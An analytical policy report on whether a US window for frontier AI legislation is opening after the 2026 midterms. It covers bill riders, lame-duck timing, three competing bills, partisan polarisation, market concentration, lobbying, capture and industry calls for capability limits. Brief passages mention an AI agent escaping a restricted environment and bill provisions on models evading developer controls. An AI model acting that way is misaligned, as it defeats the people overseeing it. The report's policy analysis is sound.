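Few bills become law on their own, so sponsors look for one that Congress will enact anyway. Their favourite is the defence authorisation, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades and few members want to vote against. As a result, sponsors add measures to it that have little to do with defence.

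The National AI Initiative Act, which created a federal programme to coordinate and promote AI research, passed as part of a defence bill. Both chambers approved the bill in December 2020. President Trump vetoed it on 23 December for reasons unrelated to AI, and by 1 January more than two-thirds of each chamber had voted to override him. A standalone AI bill would almost certainly not have brought that many members back to vote over Christmas. The strategy documents Schiff studied from the same years framed AI mainly in terms of innovation, and the Act fits that pattern, since it promotes AI and regulates very little.

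Contested measures are hard to attach to the defence bill because negotiators want it to pass and drop riders that endanger it. Supporters of preemption tried to attach it in late 2025 and failed. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, concluded in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026) that a single influential legislator can easily sink such an attempt, and that each last-minute try uses up goodwill. A rider is usually safe if the leaders of all the committees with jurisdiction over it accept it, so their agreement is the sign to look for.

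The 2020 case also took place in a lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Members who lost or are retiring can still vote, and the winners won't face voters again for two years in the House and up to six in the Senate. An outgoing majority also has a reason to pass bills before it loses control. In October 2026, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the coming lame-duck session to force through an AI bill of their choosing, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). One possibility was a reported bill from the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, though it appeared far from a deal.

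Much of the concern about a lame-duck law was that it would preempt state rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft from Senate negotiators that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. A lame-duck law like that would tighten federal rules and loosen state ones, so the outcome scale would need to record the federal and state directions separately.

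Every bill that hasn't become law dies when a Congress ends. The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce their bills, with new numbers and new committee votes. Because this happens every two years, any forecast of a bill's passage has a natural deadline.

When a bill dies at the end of a Congress, its text survives, and often so does the support for it. In mid-June 2026, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, contained one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime, including images made with AI. The Senate passed a version in December 2024, but the House didn't take it up, and it died a month later. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. So a bill's death in January isn't by itself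 a sign that a window is closing. How quickly the bill returns, and whether it has the same sponsors, is more informative.

Bill trackers help show which bills are moving, as long as someone keeps the old editions. Steptoe's August list gave the status of each bill, so a reader who had saved the earlier list could see which bills had moved over the summer. The current page alone would show only each bill's latest status.

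### What the midterms changed

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take over in January 2027. They will then schedule floor votes and choose the committee chairs, who can issue subpoenas and decide which bills get hearings and markups. If House leaders have been keeping AI bills from a vote, that obstacle could disappear the day Democrats take over.

Hearings will probably become more frequent too, because opposition parties that win a chamber use its committees to investigate the administration. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect many more hearings and subpoenas about the chip company Nvidia once Democrats take over. Members of both parties were already questioning its chief executive in December about chips that may have reached China. A doubling of AI hearings in early 2027 will therefore be weaker evidence that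 a policy window is opening than the same rise in 2025. Comparing the number with early 2019, when Democrats last took the House under President Trump, would show how much of the increase to expect from the change of party alone.

Even if Democrats had 51 senators and 225 members of the House, they would still need Republican votes. Ending a filibuster would take 9 Republican senators, and overriding a veto would take 16 Republican senators and 65 Republican members of the House. A bill with 60 to 66 Senate votes can therefore pass but can't survive a veto, so the president decides whether it becomes law.

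President Trump's position gives mixed evidence. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and, on the 29th, signed an accord on model safety with leading AI executives. The White House has since created a task force on advanced AI. A president who prefers voluntary accords might veto a binding law, or might sign one that largely copies what the administration already does.

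By Keeler's account, the new majority has a small window. Voters gave Democrats the power to set the agenda but left the presidency with the other party, so Democrats can't enact a programme by themselves. It is also hard for Democrats to argue that the public authorised them to regulate AI, because voters' main reasons were the economy and the state of democracy. A larger window would require Keeler's other route, a severe crisis.

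Some forms of oversight don't need the president's signature. Congressional committees can demand documents and take testimony under oath, Congress can refuse to fund something, and states can pass their own laws. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) considers the states the best prospect for quick, decisive action. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said in November that, starting in January, he would work with the legislature on a report recommending that the state be able to limit AI systems that improve themselves and order emergency shutdowns. A state's calendar can therefore open a window while the federal window is closed. A state law also increases the pressure on Congress, because companies that face several different state rules have more reason to want a federal one.

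### From the midterms to the presidential primaries

Leicht wrote in early 2026 that AI politics would go through three phases. Before the midterms, supporters of preemption would try to pass it and fail. A short window for a substantial federal law would open after the new Congress took office. It would close once the presidential primaries got going, around late 2027.

The argument depends on who gains from waiting. Before the midterms, congressional Democrats could expect to get at least as good a law in the next Congress, with more of the credit, and could campaign against Republicans on AI in the meantime. After the election, they lose that reason to wait. Members of both parties will have seen polls in which voters want legislation, and few will want to be on record as doing nothing. During the presidential primaries, some members will again have a reason to wait, because candidates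 will want to use AI to stand out within their own parties and a bipartisan compromise would take the issue away from them. With narrow majorities, a few members with presidential hopes could stop a bill.

Leicht also thought a veto unlikely, because Vice President Vance, the Republican front-runner in 2028, would have to defend it, and vetoing a rare agreement between the parties on AI would hurt him politically. This reasoning is sensible, but Leicht wrote before a Democratic Congress was certain, and the argument holds only if the bill has support from both parties. Vetoing a bill that most Republicans opposed would hurt Vance much less.

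So far the forecast has held up fairly well. Congress enacted no preemption law before the midterms, and the most visible frontier AI bill became more favourable to Democrats after they won. The forecast about the window is still unresolved. Leicht named no outcome or probability, but the dates are clear enough for someone to add them. A fair test would be whether a federal statute that places binding duties on frontier AI developers takes effect by 31 December 2027. The test would also need to define "takes effect", since one of the current bills would delay most of its duties by a year and a half.

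If Leicht is right, the window lasts about ten or eleven months. Of the five post-disaster laws in the table of delays above, only the thalidomide amendments and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed that quickly, and in both cases there had already been a bill or a long series of hearings. Anyone who starts drafting in January 2027 will probably be too late.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a presidential campaign closes windows. President Clinton signed a telecommunications act in February 1996 and a welfare reform that August, less than three months before he stood for re-election. Republicans in Congress had passed the welfare bill, and both sides wanted the credit. Two members of Congress seem to expect something similar in their essays for a Transformer series on the 2028 election, which Hashim and colleagues summarise. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, argues that his party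 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028, and the Democrat Lori Trahan argues that her party can't wait until then. Both are politicians making a case, so their essays are evidence of what they want colleagues to believe. But if presidential candidates in both parties decide that a law would help them, the primaries could prolong the window.

Leicht was also pessimistic about the quality of any law that passes. Members will bring settled priorities, such as child safety and jobs, and combine them with whatever else is available as they bargain. They could end up trading broad preemption for narrow rules on current harms. Leicht advises people who care about frontier AI to build their proposals into legislation on popular subjects, since negotiators will drop a separate frontier provision as soon as it gets in the way.

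### Three bills ready for the new Congress

Finished text is one of the few signs of a policy window that an observer can check directly. Three proposals for overseeing frontier AI existed by early December 2026, and one of them, a bill, changed considerably in half a year.

On 4 June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A time limit like this creates a scheduled window in Howlett's sense, because Congress would have had to decide in 2029 whether to renew the preemption. On 23 July the two introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) calls the seven weeks between draft and bill fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists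 three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and at least one other committee.

In August one of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called for a September markup and for new language on keeping models contained. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, connects this to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is a small example of Birkland's sequence, with a waiting bill, an event and a proposed amendment that responds to the event. LegiScan still listed the bill as in committee in early September.

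Trahan published a revised version on 19 November, two weeks after the election. It sets minimum federal standards that states can exceed and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. As Leicht predicted, the Democrats' improved position led to better terms, but their Republican partner, Obernolte, hasn't signed on so far. Trahan says they are still talking.

The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They released the full text as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

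| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New office in the Commerce Department | New office in the Commerce Department | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Yes, but without binding federal safety standards | Yes; each advanced model needs approval before release | Yes; Commerce Secretary can block release, with emergency orders as well |
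| Sponsors | Led by a Democrat | Led by a Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

Hashim and colleagues, who favour strict rules, rate SAFE as the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require limits on how fast a company's models gain abilities. Such limits could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

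SAFE's main weakness is its start dates. The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other duties would begin 18 months after enactment. If the president signed the bill on 30 June 2027, those duties would start at the end of December 2028, after the next presidential election and about three weeks before the inauguration. A new administration could then decide how to enforce them, or ask Congress to postpone them. The July version of FRONTIER had a quicker timetable. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three sets of rules that a new under secretary of commerce would have to write within 180 days, including the minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. With the same signing date, the rules would be due in late December 2027. Agencies often miss such deadlines, so forecasters should treat that as the earliest date, not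 the likely one.

The June draft, the July bill and the Senate negotiators' September draft all included preemption. By December none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Some of this may only reflect who was writing the bills, since Republican negotiators had left one and never joined another. Maloy's support for SAFE is better evidence of a real change. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy praised the bill for leaving room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

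Leaving out preemption avoids a dispute that held up oil-spill liability law for over a decade and still holds up national privacy law. It may also remove the main reason companies and many Republicans would accept a federal law. If Leicht is right about how the bargain will go, preemption will return in some form, which could mean that serious negotiations have begun. It would then matter whether preemption covers only frontier safety rules or every state law on AI.

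A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation had already written to Senate leaders on 16 September, asking for binding government standards, independent testing, and no override of strong state laws (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. All three December bills provide for outside testing and leave state laws alone, though FRONTIER lacks binding standards. When an advocate's request appears in bill text within three months, it is a sign that legislators are using specialists' work, which is roughly what Kingdon meant by a policy stream that is ready.

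All three proposals are less advanced than they look. SAFE is a draft that nobody has introduced. MONITOR, introduced on 3 December, will expire in a month unless Congress does something extraordinary, so its purpose is to set out a position for January. Three similar proposals can also hinder one another, since Kingdon's policy windows sometimes close because too many solutions compete. Developments worth watching for are a merger of the proposals, a committee chair adopting one text as the starting point, and a Senate companion to a House bill.

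### Polarisation as a sign of closing

Laws are easier to pass on issues that aren't associated with either party, particularly when a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, studies how AI began to lose that advantage in the American states between 2019 and 2022.

A survey emailed to all 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021 drew answers from 129 of them, in 44 states. About two-thirds said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and the parties didn't differ significantly. When asked to choose, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. The parties differed more over methods. While 67 per cent of Democrats chose formal government regulation, only 38 per cent of Republicans did, and Republicans mostly preferred lighter oversight. Republicans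 were also about 31 points less likely to support building up government expertise in AI.

Fewer than 2 per cent of legislators replied to the survey, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. The sample, about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, is also too small to be strong evidence that the parties agree. On a question that 65 per cent support, the standard error of the difference between groups of that size is about 9 points, so the survey could easily miss a real gap of 15 points. The large gaps it found over methods are more reliable than the agreement it found about goals.

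The laws they studied provide firmer evidence, because legislators had to vote.

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers tell applicants that AI will review their video interviews, and get consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Some employers using AI report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans against |
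| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test and report on whether their AI systems discriminate | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and schools pause new purchases of facial recognition | Some Republicans in favour |

Idaho's bill began as a measure against racial bias and barely got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement that the tools be free of bias but kept the openness requirement, and every legislator who voted supported the revised bill. A trade group for bail insurers had helped draft the bill because the tools threatened its members' business. In Illinois, by contrast, notice and consent requirements were uncontroversial in 2019, but two years later an amendment on racial statistics began to divide the parties, although it had no enforcement provisions.

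Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can cause a partisan split: how people define the problem, how forceful the remedy is, who takes part, and which existing policy field the subject joins. AI at first had the advantage of belonging to no settled field, so a sponsor could present facial recognition as a question about schools as well as policing and avoid some of the usual arguments about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping, by analogy with the venue shopping that Baumgartner and Jones described. In their account, windows for cooperation narrow as AI settles into fields that one party already owns, lobbyists organise, and bills move from disclosure to enforceable duties.

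The study includes only bills that became law, so it can't show how often a party split killed one. With only four cases from three states, other explanations could also fit. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed Colorado's insurance law. The following year, only two witnesses spoke against the state's facial recognition law, and six academics supported it. The strength of the opposition may matter more than the subject or the party.

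Events in Congress since then partly support and partly contradict this account. FRONTIER had three Republican sponsors in July 2026 and none of its original Republican leadership by December, which looks like narrowing. But SAFE, the most demanding of the three bills, is the only one with a Republican sponsor, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on outside testers. If forceful remedies always drove Republicans away, SAFE should be the least likely to have one. Republican support for leaving states free to regulate may partly explain why it does. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also said that he supports a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin. Voters haven't divided much by party either, since most people in both parties think AI is developing too fast.

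A simple measure of polarisation is the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who vote yes on a roll call, which runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 100 for a pure party-line vote. Tracking this score across successive AI votes in one committee would show whether polarisation is growing before a bill reaches the floor. Most bills never get a vote, and for those the best substitute is the party mix of their sponsors. That mix can overstate bipartisan support, because House members sometimes recruit sponsors in pairs, one from each party.

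The bills reintroduced in January 2027 will give an early sign of whether the two parties can still work together on AI. Guthrie and other Republican chairs will lose their chairmanships that month, and members of a new minority often find it more rewarding to oppose a bill than to share credit for it. If Maloy and several more Republicans sponsor SAFE when it is reintroduced, the parties can still cooperate. If only Democrats sponsor it, a law will have to wait for a must-pass bill or a crisis.

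## How the industry's structure and conduct open or close a window

A bill that passes committee with votes from both parties still has to overcome opposition from the companies it would regulate, and how hard that is depends partly on how established they are. Some scholars of technology have long argued that the window for controlling a new industry closes as the industry settles, because more people come to depend on things staying as they are.

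### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British philosopher of technology, gave this argument its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow". One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission, which decided in the 1900s that the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Later governments knew much more about cars, but by then whole suburbs depended on them.

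The early half of the dilemma fits AI well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that AI once looked like just another consumer app to anyone who considered only its abilities at the time. He adds that the right policies would have been difficult to design even if officials had wanted them, because AI's radical effects hadn't arrived. Safety advocates therefore asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws and data on jobs.

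In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane (2026), describes a closing window for setting up safeguards, because AI is changing faster than the institutions that govern it. Collingridge instead attributes the closing to society adapting to the technology. Lehane also had an interest in the timing. The essay came out in September 2026 and urged Congress to act before it adjourned, and a company that expects worse terms from the next Congress has good reason to say that time is short.

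Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. Opponents of American nuclear power broke its policy monopoly after about two decades, despite the enormous investments behind it. Parts of an industry also become hard to change at different speeds. Companies replace their AI models within months, so a rule about testing the next model may be little harder to introduce in 2028 than today. A data centre lasts for decades, and a business that has rebuilt its customer service around a chatbot will fight a rule that takes the chatbot away. It is therefore useful to ask what a proposal would force someone to undo.

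### What makes an industry hard to regulate

Sunk investment is the most visible force that entrenches an industry. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend well over $600 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly data centres and their equipment. Lenders expect repayment on schedule, so a rule that delays a model by six months threatens them as well as the company. Construction unions and towns that collect property tax may also oppose such a rule. But sunk investment can also make companies want regulation, because a company with a twenty-year lease values rules that won't change every two years.

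Governments and AI companies also depend on each other. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The next month the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. A government that buys an industry's products and owns some of its shares has more to lose from strict rules. Contracts and share purchases are public, so observers can track this dependence more easily than most kinds of influence.

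Companies also hire people who know how government works, and the usual worry is that officials will go easy on a future employer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) mentions an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who had helped write the White House's AI Action Plan the year before. The essay was about AI agents operating beyond human control, so hiring a former official doesn't necessarily produce a reassuring message. American lobbyists have to disclose senior government jobs they held in the previous twenty years, so former officials who register as lobbyists can be counted. That count leaves out strategists and executives who never register.

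### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure how far a few companies dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in percentage points:

*HHI* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest companies merge, the index rises by 400, because their combined share of 30 percent contributes 900 where their separate shares contributed 500. A merger always raises the index by twice the product of the two shares, here 2 × 20 × 10. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 before this merger and 2.9 after it. American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

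For AI, the answer depends heavily on the market being measured. The table uses estimates from around the start of 2026 and counts only the leading companies, so each score is a minimum.

| Market | Leading shares | HHI, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% | 1,420 |
| Business spending on language models | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |
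| Visits to chatbot websites | ChatGPT 64.5%, Gemini 21.5% | 4,620 |
| AI computing power, by chip designer | Nvidia about 60% | 3,600 |
| AI chips sold to other companies | Nvidia about 80% | 6,400 |

The cloud figures come from Synergy Research, the business spending figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, and the website visits from Similarweb. Anthropic led in business spending but had only about 2 per cent of chatbot visits. Nvidia's score falls by almost half when the market includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. These shares change quickly, so an old score isn't good evidence that the industry has settled.

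The index also treats companies as independent when they aren't. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Sales are the wrong measure for some kinds of oversight. If the concern is a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, the relevant number is how many developers could train one within, say, a year, including developers abroad and those who give their models away.

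Market concentration matters politically because small groups organise more easily. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when thousands of people would each gain a little from a policy, most leave the lobbying to others, while a few companies with a lot at stake will pay for it themselves. A rising HHI in the market that a bill covers is therefore a slow-moving sign that organised opposition to the bill will get stronger.

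### Lobbying and election money

Federal filings show how fast the AI developers built up their presence in Washington.

| Federal lobbying | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | about $3 million |
| Meta, on all subjects | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | $26.3 million |

OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted 458 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. Full-year figures for 2026 won't exist until lobbyists file their fourth-quarter reports, due on 20 January 2027.

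These totals are hard to interpret. The filings don't divide spending by subject, so Meta's total includes privacy, tax and everything else it lobbies on. They also leave out advertising and grants to think tanks. More lobbying can also mean that a window is opening, since companies spend more when they expect a law. Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Policy hadn't changed on about six in ten of them after four years, and the side with more money won only slightly more often than chance. Money probably has more effect in keeping subjects off the agenda, which wouldn't show up in a sample of issues that lobbyists were already working on.

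Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light federal regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the committee's biggest donor was Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both networks set up separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, so the Democratic victory in November doesn't show whether voters backed either network's position.

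What legislators do after an election is better evidence of a committee's influence than its win rate, because donors like to back candidates who are going to win anyway. Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that spent about $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, on advertisements that mostly didn't mention cryptocurrency. Brown lost, and in July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the dollar). Several things helped the law pass, including a friendly president. For AI, the comparable sign in 2027 would be that members who had supported strict bills don't sponsor them again, especially members whom neither committee had targeted.

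### Research on regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends its regulation towards private benefit at the public's expense. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals over others.

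| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what information officials get | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Interviews with 17 people show which channels experts notice, but not how often those channels work. The list still helps correct for what the lobbying totals miss, because most of the channels on it would never appear in a disclosure filing.

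The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has proposed a stricter standard for showing capture. A researcher needs a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move. People often claim capture when they have shown only that a company lobbied.

Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft AI safety bill and reported on it on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's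 controls.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators. The draft required the court to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the company and its users, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. But its rules on companies' security and on models that escape containment were stronger than those in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

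The draft's worst feature by Collingridge's standard is its rigidity. He thought that governments facing the dilemma should choose policies whose mistakes show up early and are easy to fix. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so every correction would have needed another act of Congress. Hashim feared that such a law could "slam" the policy window shut, which fits Kingdon's point that windows close once people think they have dealt with a problem.

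In Carpenter's terms, the industry's effort was clear, but policy hadn't moved. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive once the draft was public. By 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). These few days fit well with Culpepper's argument that business does best on subjects nobody is watching. The argument also suggests checking whether drafts and amendments reach reporters before or after the committee vote.

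### Companies that ask for limits

Companies usually try to close a window for tighter rules, but in late 2026 the leaders of two of the largest AI developers publicly asked for limits on their own products.

The exchange began on 22 November, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on a measure called perplexity and suggested using it to set common limits. On 30 November Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, turned the idea into a proposal with two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The second is that a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each limit.

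Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability, *p*, to each word that actually comes next (strictly, to each token, which may be part of a word). Over *N* words:

*perplexity* = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*]

If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

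Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal still counts only as attention on the outcome scale, because OpenAI hasn't promised to stop at any particular score.

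Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies can game it, and a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning. Developers first train a model to predict text, the stage that perplexity measures, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems. Two OpenAI models show how much the second stage can add. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability.

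*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), an outside analysis, finds the idea worthwhile even though the limit can be gamed. In its extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives any word containing it a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity is infinite. It would appear useless by this measure and still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but might miss subtler ones.

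Larsen and colleagues' other main worry is overhang. If a limit stops companies from training better models but not from discovering better methods, the unused methods pile up. When someone lifts or breaks the limit, capabilities could jump, much as policy does in the friction model. They still think the delay would be worth it, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance.

The argument over the metric matters to anyone watching the policy window because a law needs something to measure. The obvious alternative, the amount of computing power used in training, is getting less reliable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, cites Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's frontier AI law uses 10²⁶ as its threshold. Whether those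 models fall below it depends on what counts as training, since the law includes computing power used for later modifications. If legislators start writing perplexity or a similar score into bills, the technical side of the policy stream will have moved forward.

### Why the companies might be asking

The simplest explanation is that the companies' leaders are frightened. The best evidence is that they have done things that put their companies at a competitive disadvantage. Constantin reports that in September, after an AI agent got out of a restricted environment, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pachocki said that publishing the scores gives competitors "a clearer picture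 of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Staff were worried too, and Nolan reported in July that they had asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Outsiders can't check how much OpenAI gave up by pausing, because only OpenAI knows how long the pause lasted and what it would otherwise have trained. But a short pause doesn't show that the alarm was fake. A company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did, but fears being the only one, would pause briefly and then call for shared rules, and OpenAI has made this argument.

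The companies might instead want preemption, and Anthropic's conduct gives this some support. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless Congress passed a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's October draft overrode state laws and, in its critics' view, wasn't rigorous. The company's spokesperson said the draft set out the same framework it had promoted since June, so Anthropic may have a lower standard of rigour than its critics do. OpenAI supports state laws until Congress acts. Lehane hopes that states will converge on similar safeguards and that Congress will then adopt them nationally, which would be a gentler way for the company to get one set of rules.

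A third possibility is that the companies want to keep smaller rivals out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Most of the public evidence is against this explanation. Lehane wants the rules to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt startups, and a perplexity limit would bind the leaders first and let others catch up. The final law could still differ, especially if it selected companies by computing power, because an efficient leader could then fall below the threshold while a less efficient newcomer exceeded it.

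Moral and commercial motives can coexist. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. A single company can also have both motives, as when its chief scientist is alarmed about AI while its lobbyists look for the least costly law that would ease that concern.

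| What a company does | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Endorses a binding federal bill that leaves stronger state laws in place | Alarm |
| Lets outsiders verify a pause and publish what they find | Alarm |
| Withdraws support for a bill once preemption comes out | Preemption |
| Fights new state laws while it praises federal ones | Preemption |
| Opposes exemptions for small developers, or asks for costly licences for all | Barrier to rivals |

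None of the three bills from late 2026 overrides stronger state laws, so if OpenAI or Anthropic campaigned for one as written, a wish for preemption would be a hard explanation to defend. The timing of support also matters. In September Lehane endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support, but the legislature had already passed them. The governor could still have vetoed them, so the endorsement had some value, but much less than it would have had while opponents were still trying to weaken the text in committee.

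Political spending is another way to judge how far to trust the November proposal. Brockman co-wrote it and was also, as of April, the largest donor to Leading the Future, a committee that backs candidates friendly to the industry. The proposal will deserve more trust if the committee starts supporting legislators who write binding safety bills, or if Brockman stops funding it.

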